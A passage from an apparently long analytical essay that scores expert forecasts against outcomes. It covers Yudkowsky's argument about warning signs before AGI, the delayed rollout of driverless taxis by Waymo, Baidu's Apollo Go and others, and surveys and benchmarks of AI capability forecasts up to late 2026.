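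A reader of the essay used a twenty-sided die to explain why such cases will occur even if forecasters are perfect. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1. Similarly, if a technology has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, an ideal forecaster will say "about twenty years" every year until it arrives. The chance that it arrives within two years of any such forecast is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 percent. Among 100 such technologies, about ten would arrive within two years of a given forecast, and a book of bad predictions could be compiled from those cases alone.

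Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection. He says that a forecast of fifty years does not mean the thing will happen in two, only that experts feel the same way whether it is near or far. In that case, Bayes' rule gives

P(near | doubt) = P(near) · P(doubt | near) / P(doubt) = P(near)

because doubt is equally common in both situations. Expert skepticism would then be no evidence that AGI is far away, and no evidence that it is close. A second reader disputed even this much, arguing that the absence of visible signs should count at least weakly against a breakthrough being imminent. On the discussion site MetaFilter, a commenter added that AI had "the exact opposite problem," since people had called it ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive.

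The essay's practical advice doesn't depend on how often surprises occur. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that if aliens were due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. If a danger is large enough and preparation takes long enough, a modest chance of a short timeline is reason enough to start.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni disagreed, arguing that certain achievements would give warning before human-level AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that these warnings might come too late. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has passed several proposed signs, including winning at chess and Go, without wide agreement that AGI was imminent. This record so far supports Yudkowsky on one point.

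The history of fission supports the essay less well. On January 25, 1939, weeks after the discovery, the physicist John Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" By the end of April, German officials had banned exports of uranium compounds and the British government was trying to buy Belgian uranium. Specialists recognized the importance of fission almost at once, although they argued for another year about whether a bomb was practical.

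### How to build an unselected sample

Researchers could measure how often experts miss a breakthrough that is close, but nobody seems to have done so for a broad range of technologies. They would first need a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every proposed invention that *Scientific American* described in 1900, rather than a list of famous inventions or bad predictions.

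Next, the researchers would collect every dated expert opinion on each invention, including the dull ones. Newspapers prefer striking remarks, so technical journals and the minutes of engineering societies would be better sources. People who don't know the outcomes would then classify the opinions, for instance as "within five years," "decades away" or "impossible." The researchers would look up what happened only after that, using a fixed definition of arrival and a fixed cutoff date.

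The number they want is

(inventions called decades away that arrived within five years) / (all inventions called decades away)

They would also need the same fraction for inventions that experts expected soon. If 5 percent of the "decades away" group and 30 percent of the "soon" group arrived within five years, expert opinion would be informative despite some badly wrong predictions. If the two fractions were equal, Yudkowsky would be right that experts sound equally doubtful about near and distant inventions. Inventions that had not arrived by the cutoff date would have to stay in the denominator, since removing them would bring back the bias the exercise is meant to avoid.

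Researchers can also build such a sample from new predictions. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking AI researchers what they are confident AI will not achieve within a certain number of years. Yudkowsky had already asked a panel of well-known researchers at a conference to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage in two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a score on a language-understanding test, which anyone could check after two years.

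## Driverless cars

The failed predictions about driverless cars are easier to check than most, because companies attached dates to their promises and some regulators now count the rides. A driverless car carries passengers with nobody inside ready to take the wheel, though remote staff may give it guidance.

### Forecasts made from 2012 to 2019

| Made | By | Forecast | On the road at that date |
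|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | 2017: selected Phoenix-area residents rode with a safety driver at the wheel |
| Aug. 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models ready by 2020 | 2020: Nissan's systems still needed an attentive driver |
| Jan. 2014 | IHS Automotive, analysts | About 230,000 self-driving cars sold in 2025 | 2025: several thousand robotaxis in service worldwide |
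| Dec. 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | 2017: Teslas needed constant supervision |
| Aug. 2016 | Ford | A mass-produced car with no steering wheel in ride services by 2021 | 2021: a small Miami trial in ordinary cars with safety drivers |
| Sept. 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides self-driving within five years, and private car ownership nearly over in big US cities by 2025 | Neither happened |
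| Nov. 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | 2019: none, and its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch |
| Mar. 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, by about 2022 | 2022: hundreds of cars |
| Apr. 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | 2020: none from Tesla |

Google's car project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Brin's forecast came closest, since members of the public did ride in the cars in 2017, but somebody still sat at the wheel. All the other forecasts were too optimistic, some by a factor of a hundred or more. In 2016, IHS raised its 2025 figure to about 600,000, which made it less accurate.

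These are forecasts that people remember, and people remember the bold ones that failed. There were more careful forecasts at the time. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said the technology might be three years away in some places and thirty in others, starting where the weather was good and the roads were easy. By late 2019 Waymo was giving a few passengers driverless rides in the Phoenix suburbs. Rodney Brooks was too pessimistic. In his dated predictions of January 2018, he expected no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pickup points in a major US city before 2032, but Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. (Brooks could reply that the cars don't always stop exactly where the rider asks.)

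### Rides, cars and cities

Waymo first drove on public roads with nobody at the wheel in 2017, and it opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. It gave about 700,000 driverless rides in 2023 and about 4 million in 2024. The company's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports more than 14 million for 2025.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Cars | Areas served |
|---|---|---|---|
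| May 2023 | about 10,000 | not published | 2 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | about 700 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | about 1,500 | 4 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | about 3,000 | 6 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | about 3,800 (in May) | about 10 |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 | 4,488 | 15 |

Quartz reported the 2024 figure, which was double that May's 50,000. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) gives the February figure, and Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* gives the March one. The latest fleet size is the number of cars in a November recall, which Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The count of 15 metropolitan areas is from Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026).

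The number of cities Waymo serves overstates how widely people use it. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, according to an analysis of California Public Utilities Commission data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If its weekly total across all cities was only slightly above half a million, California accounted for roughly two-thirds of its rides.

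Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. Cruise lost its California permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon owns, don't match Waymo's scale, according to the Miami Herald.

The closest competitor is Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese search company Baidu. It gave 2.2 million driverless rides in the second quarter of 2025, up 148 percent in a year, and operated or tested in 16 cities, according to Bamboo Works' *Baidu's Apollo Go tops global robotaxi market with 14 million rides*. CleanTechnica's *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (2026) reported 3.4 million rides in the fourth quarter, about 260,000 a week and three times as many as a year earlier. Jessica (2026), relaying Baidu's results in May 2026, gave a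 peak of more than 350,000 orders in a week.

Growth then seems to have stalled. On March 31, 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, the company's largest market, and the service there shut down. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reported about 34 million autonomous kilometers for the third quarter and a total of over 390 million by the end of October. The total a year earlier was over 240 million (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Robotaxi Service Expands to 22 Cities*, 2025), so Apollo Go averaged about 37 million per quarter in between. Its third quarter was slightly below that average, although the service had reached 30 cities.

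Two smaller Chinese companies are still growing. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had over 1,800 vehicles by the end of July, according to the business site 虎嗅's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026).

### Waymo's growth on two scales

Waymo gave at most 10,000 rides a week from 2020 to May 2023. Weekly rides reached 50,000 in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, and then almost stopped rising. On a chart, the service would probably appear to take off in 2024. Growth was nearly linear from May 2024 to March 2026, with weekly rides rising by 200,000 in the first eleven months or so and 250,000 in the next eleven.

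If one centimeter instead stands for a doubling, the line rises 2.3 centimeters between May 2023 and May 2024, when rides grew fivefold, another 2.3 by April 2025, and only one in the next eleven months. Waymo's rides therefore grew at a steady proportional rate from a small base for two years, including during the 2024 surge, and then grew more slowly. The surge looks sudden on the first chart for the same reason that hybrid corn did.

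Growth since March is harder to measure, because Waymo has kept giving the same figure of more than half a million rides a week. FutureSearch, an automated forecasting service, estimates that weekly rides in late November were between 550,000 and 700,000, partly because weekly driverless miles had risen by about 50 percent since the second quarter. Even 700,000 would be growth of only about 70 percent a year. Miles may also be a poor guide to rides. Hubbard found that in California, Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides, and 47.9 percent of the miles had no rider aboard.

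Apollo Go's growth rate rose from 148 to about 200 percent a year during 2025, before the Wuhan breakdown. That is some evidence of real acceleration, but the rise lasted only a few quarters.

### Limits on ability and limits on rollout

People usually attribute the delay to rare situations, the difficulty of proving safety, regulation and the cost of each vehicle. Rare situations limit what the cars can do, while the other three mostly limit how quickly a company can put working cars on more roads.

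**Rare situations.** A car can handle ordinary traffic and still fail when a road is flooded or a police officer waves it to a stop. Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in early May 2026 because some had driven into flooded roads (Miami Herald). Such a recall is usually a software update. Waymo then recalled 3,871 cars because some had passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

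Freeways show how long such a problem can last. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May and resumed them in late July. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed section of a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Its cars kept running on ordinary streets. Waymo's cars can therefore do the job on city streets but can't yet do it reliably on freeways with roadworks, so a driverless car's ability can't be judged by a single threshold.

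Driverless cars also still get help from remote staff. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 at which staff assisted a car, about one for every 200 miles.

The Wuhan breakdown had a different cause. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and were programmed to stop where they were. It says that 80 to 100 cars stalled and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Baidu had not published its own explanation by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A draft national standard now requires cars to cope by themselves when the connection fails. This problem appears only after a company has grown, because it takes many cars stopping at once to block a city's main roads.

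**Proving safety.** Fatal crashes are so rare that it takes an enormous distance to show that a car causes fewer of them than people do. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND worked this out in 2016. If the chance of a fatal crash is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p, that chance must be at most 5 percent:

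(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show statistically that they are at least as safe. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Strictly speaking, the software should also stay the same throughout the test, but companies update it often.

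A company therefore needs a large fleet to prove that its cars are safe, but regulators may want that proof before they allow a large fleet. Proof becomes easier to get as a fleet grows. Waymo (2026) reported 270 million autonomous miles in September, and at its recent pace of 6 million a week it could drive another 275 million in under a year. Injuries are common enough to compare after only about 4 million miles. Waymo estimates that its cars have prevented 841 crashes with injuries, although that figure depends on how the company calculates what human drivers would have done on the same roads.

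**Regulation.** The clearest example of a pure rollout delay is in California. On November 21, 2025, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a much larger area for Waymo's driverless service, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then had to ask the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve its updated passenger safety plan, as its *Advice Letter 0004* explains. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) granted the request on August 14, 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval.

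Some regulation responds to failures in what the cars can do, as the freeway ban did. China stopped issuing new permits after the Wuhan breakdown, and the suspension held back Pony.ai and WeRide as well as Baidu (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026). The authorities resumed issuing permits in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026).

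Regulation can't explain most of the early misses, though. Arizona had welcomed driverless cars since 2015, so if permission had been the main obstacle, robotaxis would have been common in Phoenix by 2019. Tesla and Ford didn't have a car that could drive without a human driver, in Arizona or elsewhere.

**Cost per vehicle.** Pony.ai cut the cost of the parts in its self-driving equipment by 70 percent with its latest generation, and Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that each car now covers its own running costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The company still loses money after paying for research and for starting in new cities. Better driving also lowers costs, because cars that need less remote help and have fewer crashes are cheaper to run. Pony.ai says insuring one of its newest cars costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about half in 2025.

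More cars might not have meant more rides in the summer of 2026. Waymo gave about 20 rides per car per day in August 2024 and 24 in April 2025. In November 2026 it gave about 16, or 22 if FutureSearch's highest estimate is right. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that the freeway pause left the cars poorly distributed.

The main obstacle seems to have changed from running a driverless service at all to expanding one. Until about 2020, nobody could run one even on easy roads. Waymo could from 2020, but it took more than five years to reach 500,000 rides a week. Even in late November 2026 it was driving only about 6 million miles a week, roughly one ten-thousandth of all driving in the United States. Someone who had correctly forecast the first driverless taxi service could still have been badly wrong about the number of driverless cars on the road.

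### Scoring both halves of Amara's law

Driverless cars fit the short-run half of the law. The carmakers and technology companies building the cars, as well as outside analysts, expected too much within two to five years. The list is not a random sample, but it includes Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Waymo, which were a large part of the industry.

Waymo has been overoptimistic even since its cars began to work. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying to expect "one million trips per week" by the end of 2026. With a month to go, the company was probably at 55 to 70 percent of that. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that it also wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. It had announced the same number of Jaguars, 20,000, in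 2018. But Waymo did meet its bold May 2023 target of ten times as many weekly rides by the following summer.

The claim that people underestimate long-run change has much weaker support. It would need forecasts from those years that proved too low, and Brooks's is the only one here. IHS looked eleven years ahead and Zimmer nine, and both expected far too much. An investor who cites Waymo's recent growth as proof that people underestimated driverless cars is comparing it with the pessimism of about 2020 to 2023, when several companies gave up. To prove the point, the investor would need dated forecasts from that period that were too low.

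Other forecasts are for years still to come. In 2017 the think tank RethinkX predicted that on-demand driverless cars could provide 95 percent of American passenger miles by 2030. Reaching that share would now require growth of several thousandfold in four years. In 2016 IHS forecast sales of 21 million self-driving cars in 2035. If companies are adding 5,000 to 10,000 robotaxis a year worldwide, annual additions would have to double every nine or ten months to reach 21 million in 2035. Waymo's fleet took more than a year to double from about 2,500 cars in November 2025.

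## Forecasts of AI capabilities scored against results to 2026

The first forecasts about AI, like those about driverless cars, were much too hopeful. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do."

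Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI* reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years away. The experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs and of predictions that had already failed. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* mentions a 2012 finding that experts' long-run predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's. For dates still in the future, though, a review can show only that the two groups made similar predictions, not that they are equally accurate.

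In the past few years most forecasters have made the opposite error and expected too little, at least of what AI can do.

### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, the group that searched 38 technology trends for jumps, also surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds of the survey since 2016. One question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

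| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The first two dates come from Grace (2022), *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and the third from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift toward earlier dates, but the first survey it lists, by Müller and Bostrom, put even odds at around midcentury, and the next date, 2061, was later. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the date for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*.

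The wording of the question affects the forecasts even more than the year of the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 results, reports that the researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. That is 69 years after 2047, their date for machines that beat people at every task. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to fill every occupation not long afterward. Such a large gap between answers to two nearly equivalent questions suggests that most respondents didn't have a firm date in mind.

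It is too early to score any of those dates, but one forecast from the next survey, in December 2024, has already proved too late. The median estimate was that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. AI solved one in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

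A 50 percent chance by 2054 still leaves some chance for every earlier year. If the chance were the same each year, it would be about 2.3 percent annually and 4 percent over the first 21 months. The researchers' forecast therefore allowed for the result but made it unlikely.

### Mathematics from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students, by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

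The participants also underestimated AI on three other tests, though the specialists did so less than the superforecasters. On a set of competition mathematics problems, superforecasters gave the score that AI reached a 9.3 percent chance, and specialists gave it 21.4 percent. The figures were 7.2 and 25 percent for a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 20.1 and 43.5 percent for a reading test.

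FrontierMath, a harder test, has hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. The best score was 2 percent in late 2024, until OpenAI's o3 model reached 24 percent that December. The best score rose to 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd, who writes about AI, had forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030, and was more optimistic than most.

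Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas. The Millennium problem that AI solved concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution stops making sense, within a finite time. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that it can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The case without a force is still open. OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing for the 166-page solution, and one of its models verified the answer in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

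People also contributed crucial ideas. The solution builds on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed in recent years, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of the last steps. This matters for scoring because "AI solves a problem" could mean that AI did everything or just the part nobody else could.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

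Hardly anyone had forecast results like these for 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was an exception, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy."

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a forecast that looks much better. Its experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This has happened, so the forecast was on the right side of 50 percent. But if the chance is the same every year, 60 percent by 2040 implies only about 7 percent by September 2026, so a long deadline can make a forecast that expected slow progress look accurate.

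### Coding, revenue and use at work

Each month, Murphy and colleagues ask their LEAP panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere for precise forecasts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared several of the forecasts with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
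| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people did with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The forecast for work was too low by a small number of percentage points, but the actual share was more than 40 percent higher than forecast. Experts also expected 18 percent of work hours to be assisted by AI by 2030. If shares of hours and tasks are comparable, the share would have to grow about 26 percent a year to reach that level from 5.7 percent.

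The coding forecasts were proved wrong soonest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro soon after the survey closed. That was already above Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, which was high for the panel. But the panelists disagreed a lot. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030, which is still low, but less so.

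Todd's overall ranking puts the forecasts of superforecasters and the public furthest below the results, and those of AI experts somewhat closer. Superforecasters earned their reputation as the best forecasters available mainly on geopolitical events, where things often stay as they are.

Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, cites a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. By July 2026 several models were statistically level with superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

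### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress in a unit that is easier to interpret than a test score. The task time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

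Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of success. Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon. If β is 0.8, a model with a 50 percent horizon of twelve hours has an 80 percent horizon of about two hours. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a twelve-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person twelve hours.

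When a LEAP survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

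The same experts expected an 80 percent horizon of eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, or one every twenty months over four years. Horizons had been doubling almost twice a year since 2019, so the median expert was forecasting a sharp slowdown, perhaps without realizing it.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third among 421 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025 and now works at METR, started from the trend in METR's results to forecast the end of 2026. On January 14, 2026, the best model on METR's tasks was Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50 percent horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress might have been faster than the trend, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than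 about 40.

In February METR estimated the time horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, at about twelve hours. Seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was much too conservative. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would bring the horizon to 24 hours. Cotra's new guess was that it would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

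The evidence was weaker than it appears from the two headline numbers. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure might barely have exceeded the estimate for the previous model. The test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and Cotra pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

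In November METR reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours for publicly available models on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison with earlier forecasts is inconclusive because the tasks changed, but 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median and far below 100 hours, so the forecast she abandoned may end the year closer to the result than the one that replaced it.

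### Small gains on a logarithmic scale

Todd traces some of the misses to a mistake about percentages. Suppose a model's score on a hard test rises from 2 to 4 percent in a year. A forecaster who expects the score to keep rising by two points a year will predict 10 percent after three more years, while one who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32 percent. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as a rise from 10 to 20, but Todd reports having treated it like a rise from 10 to 12.

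An AI that scores 4 percent on a test may be only four doublings from doing most of it, but people who see that score think AI can't do the test. The same illusion made hybrid corn look as if it took off suddenly.

Scores can't double forever, so near the top it is better to track the odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems not solved. FrontierMath's odds were 0.02 at a score of 2 percent, 0.32 at 24 percent, 0.67 at 40 percent and 16 at 94 percent. They roughly doubled during 2025 and then grew more than twentyfold in the first nine months of 2026. A forecaster who extended the odds' 2025 growth rate would have expected a score only slightly above 50 percent by September. The scale therefore explains part of Todd's miss, and the rest came from a real acceleration in progress.

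Todd names that as another cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old and new rates. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that METR's horizon had been doubling every 210 days historically and every 135 days in 2025. Over eighteen months, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 6 and the faster one by about 17.

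### Forecasts that were right or too early

A survey with short horizons and fixed dates gives a more balanced record. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
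| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were an unusual group. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and most had come through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Yet even they underestimated revenue by almost half, because many assumed it would grow two- or threefold in a year and it grew nearly fivefold. They did well on FrontierMath partly because some of them answered after OpenAI announced o3's score. The median forecast of those who answered earlier was below that score, so it was already too low by the end of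 2024.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of faster progress than has occurred. It is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. They therefore thought progress would more likely than not be slower than in the scenario.

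In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was about 65 percent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. At that rate, thirteen months of the scenario take twenty months. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Its revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

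The grade depends a good deal on the grader's choices. Progress on METR's horizon was 66 percent as fast as the curve in the published graph predicted, but that graph contained an error, and the figure against a corrected curve was 104 percent. In July 2026 the two forecasters raised their overall grade to about 75 percent, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. The forecasters had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench, so some of the improvement may come from the change of questions. Their biggest remaining error was about how much public attention AI would get.

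The direction of the error changed in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the estimated speedup put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup was below 4 percent even under their most aggressive model.

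Company leaders' forecasts were also too early, but in Todd's view not by much. When a leader promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen would have worked well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher assessment. By September it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and counted only the Olympiad gold medal as a hit. The misses were forecasts by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and an older one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about radiologists. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so they are more extravagant than a random sample would be. It also scores a delay of one year the same as a delay of decades, while Todd considers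 how long the delay was.

Greenblatt was also early. He had thought it plausible that METR's 50 percent horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, but the best model was at about five hours in January 2026 and passed eight in February, about six months after his date.

Most forecasters were about right on output and jobs, including those who were far too cautious about mathematics. Todd wrote in 2025 that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while," and finds that AI has not had a large effect on GDP or employment. The two results are consistent if a technology's economic effects come well after the ability, as they did with electric motors, or if the effects turn out to be small.

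### What eighteen months of misses can prove

The misses are evidence against the short-run half of Amara's law. Over horizons of a few months to three years, most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities. Company leaders' forecasts fit the law better, but they have the strongest reasons to promise early results. The 2054 forecast gives some support to the long-run half, but it is only one question, and Simon's twenty-year forecast was too optimistic.

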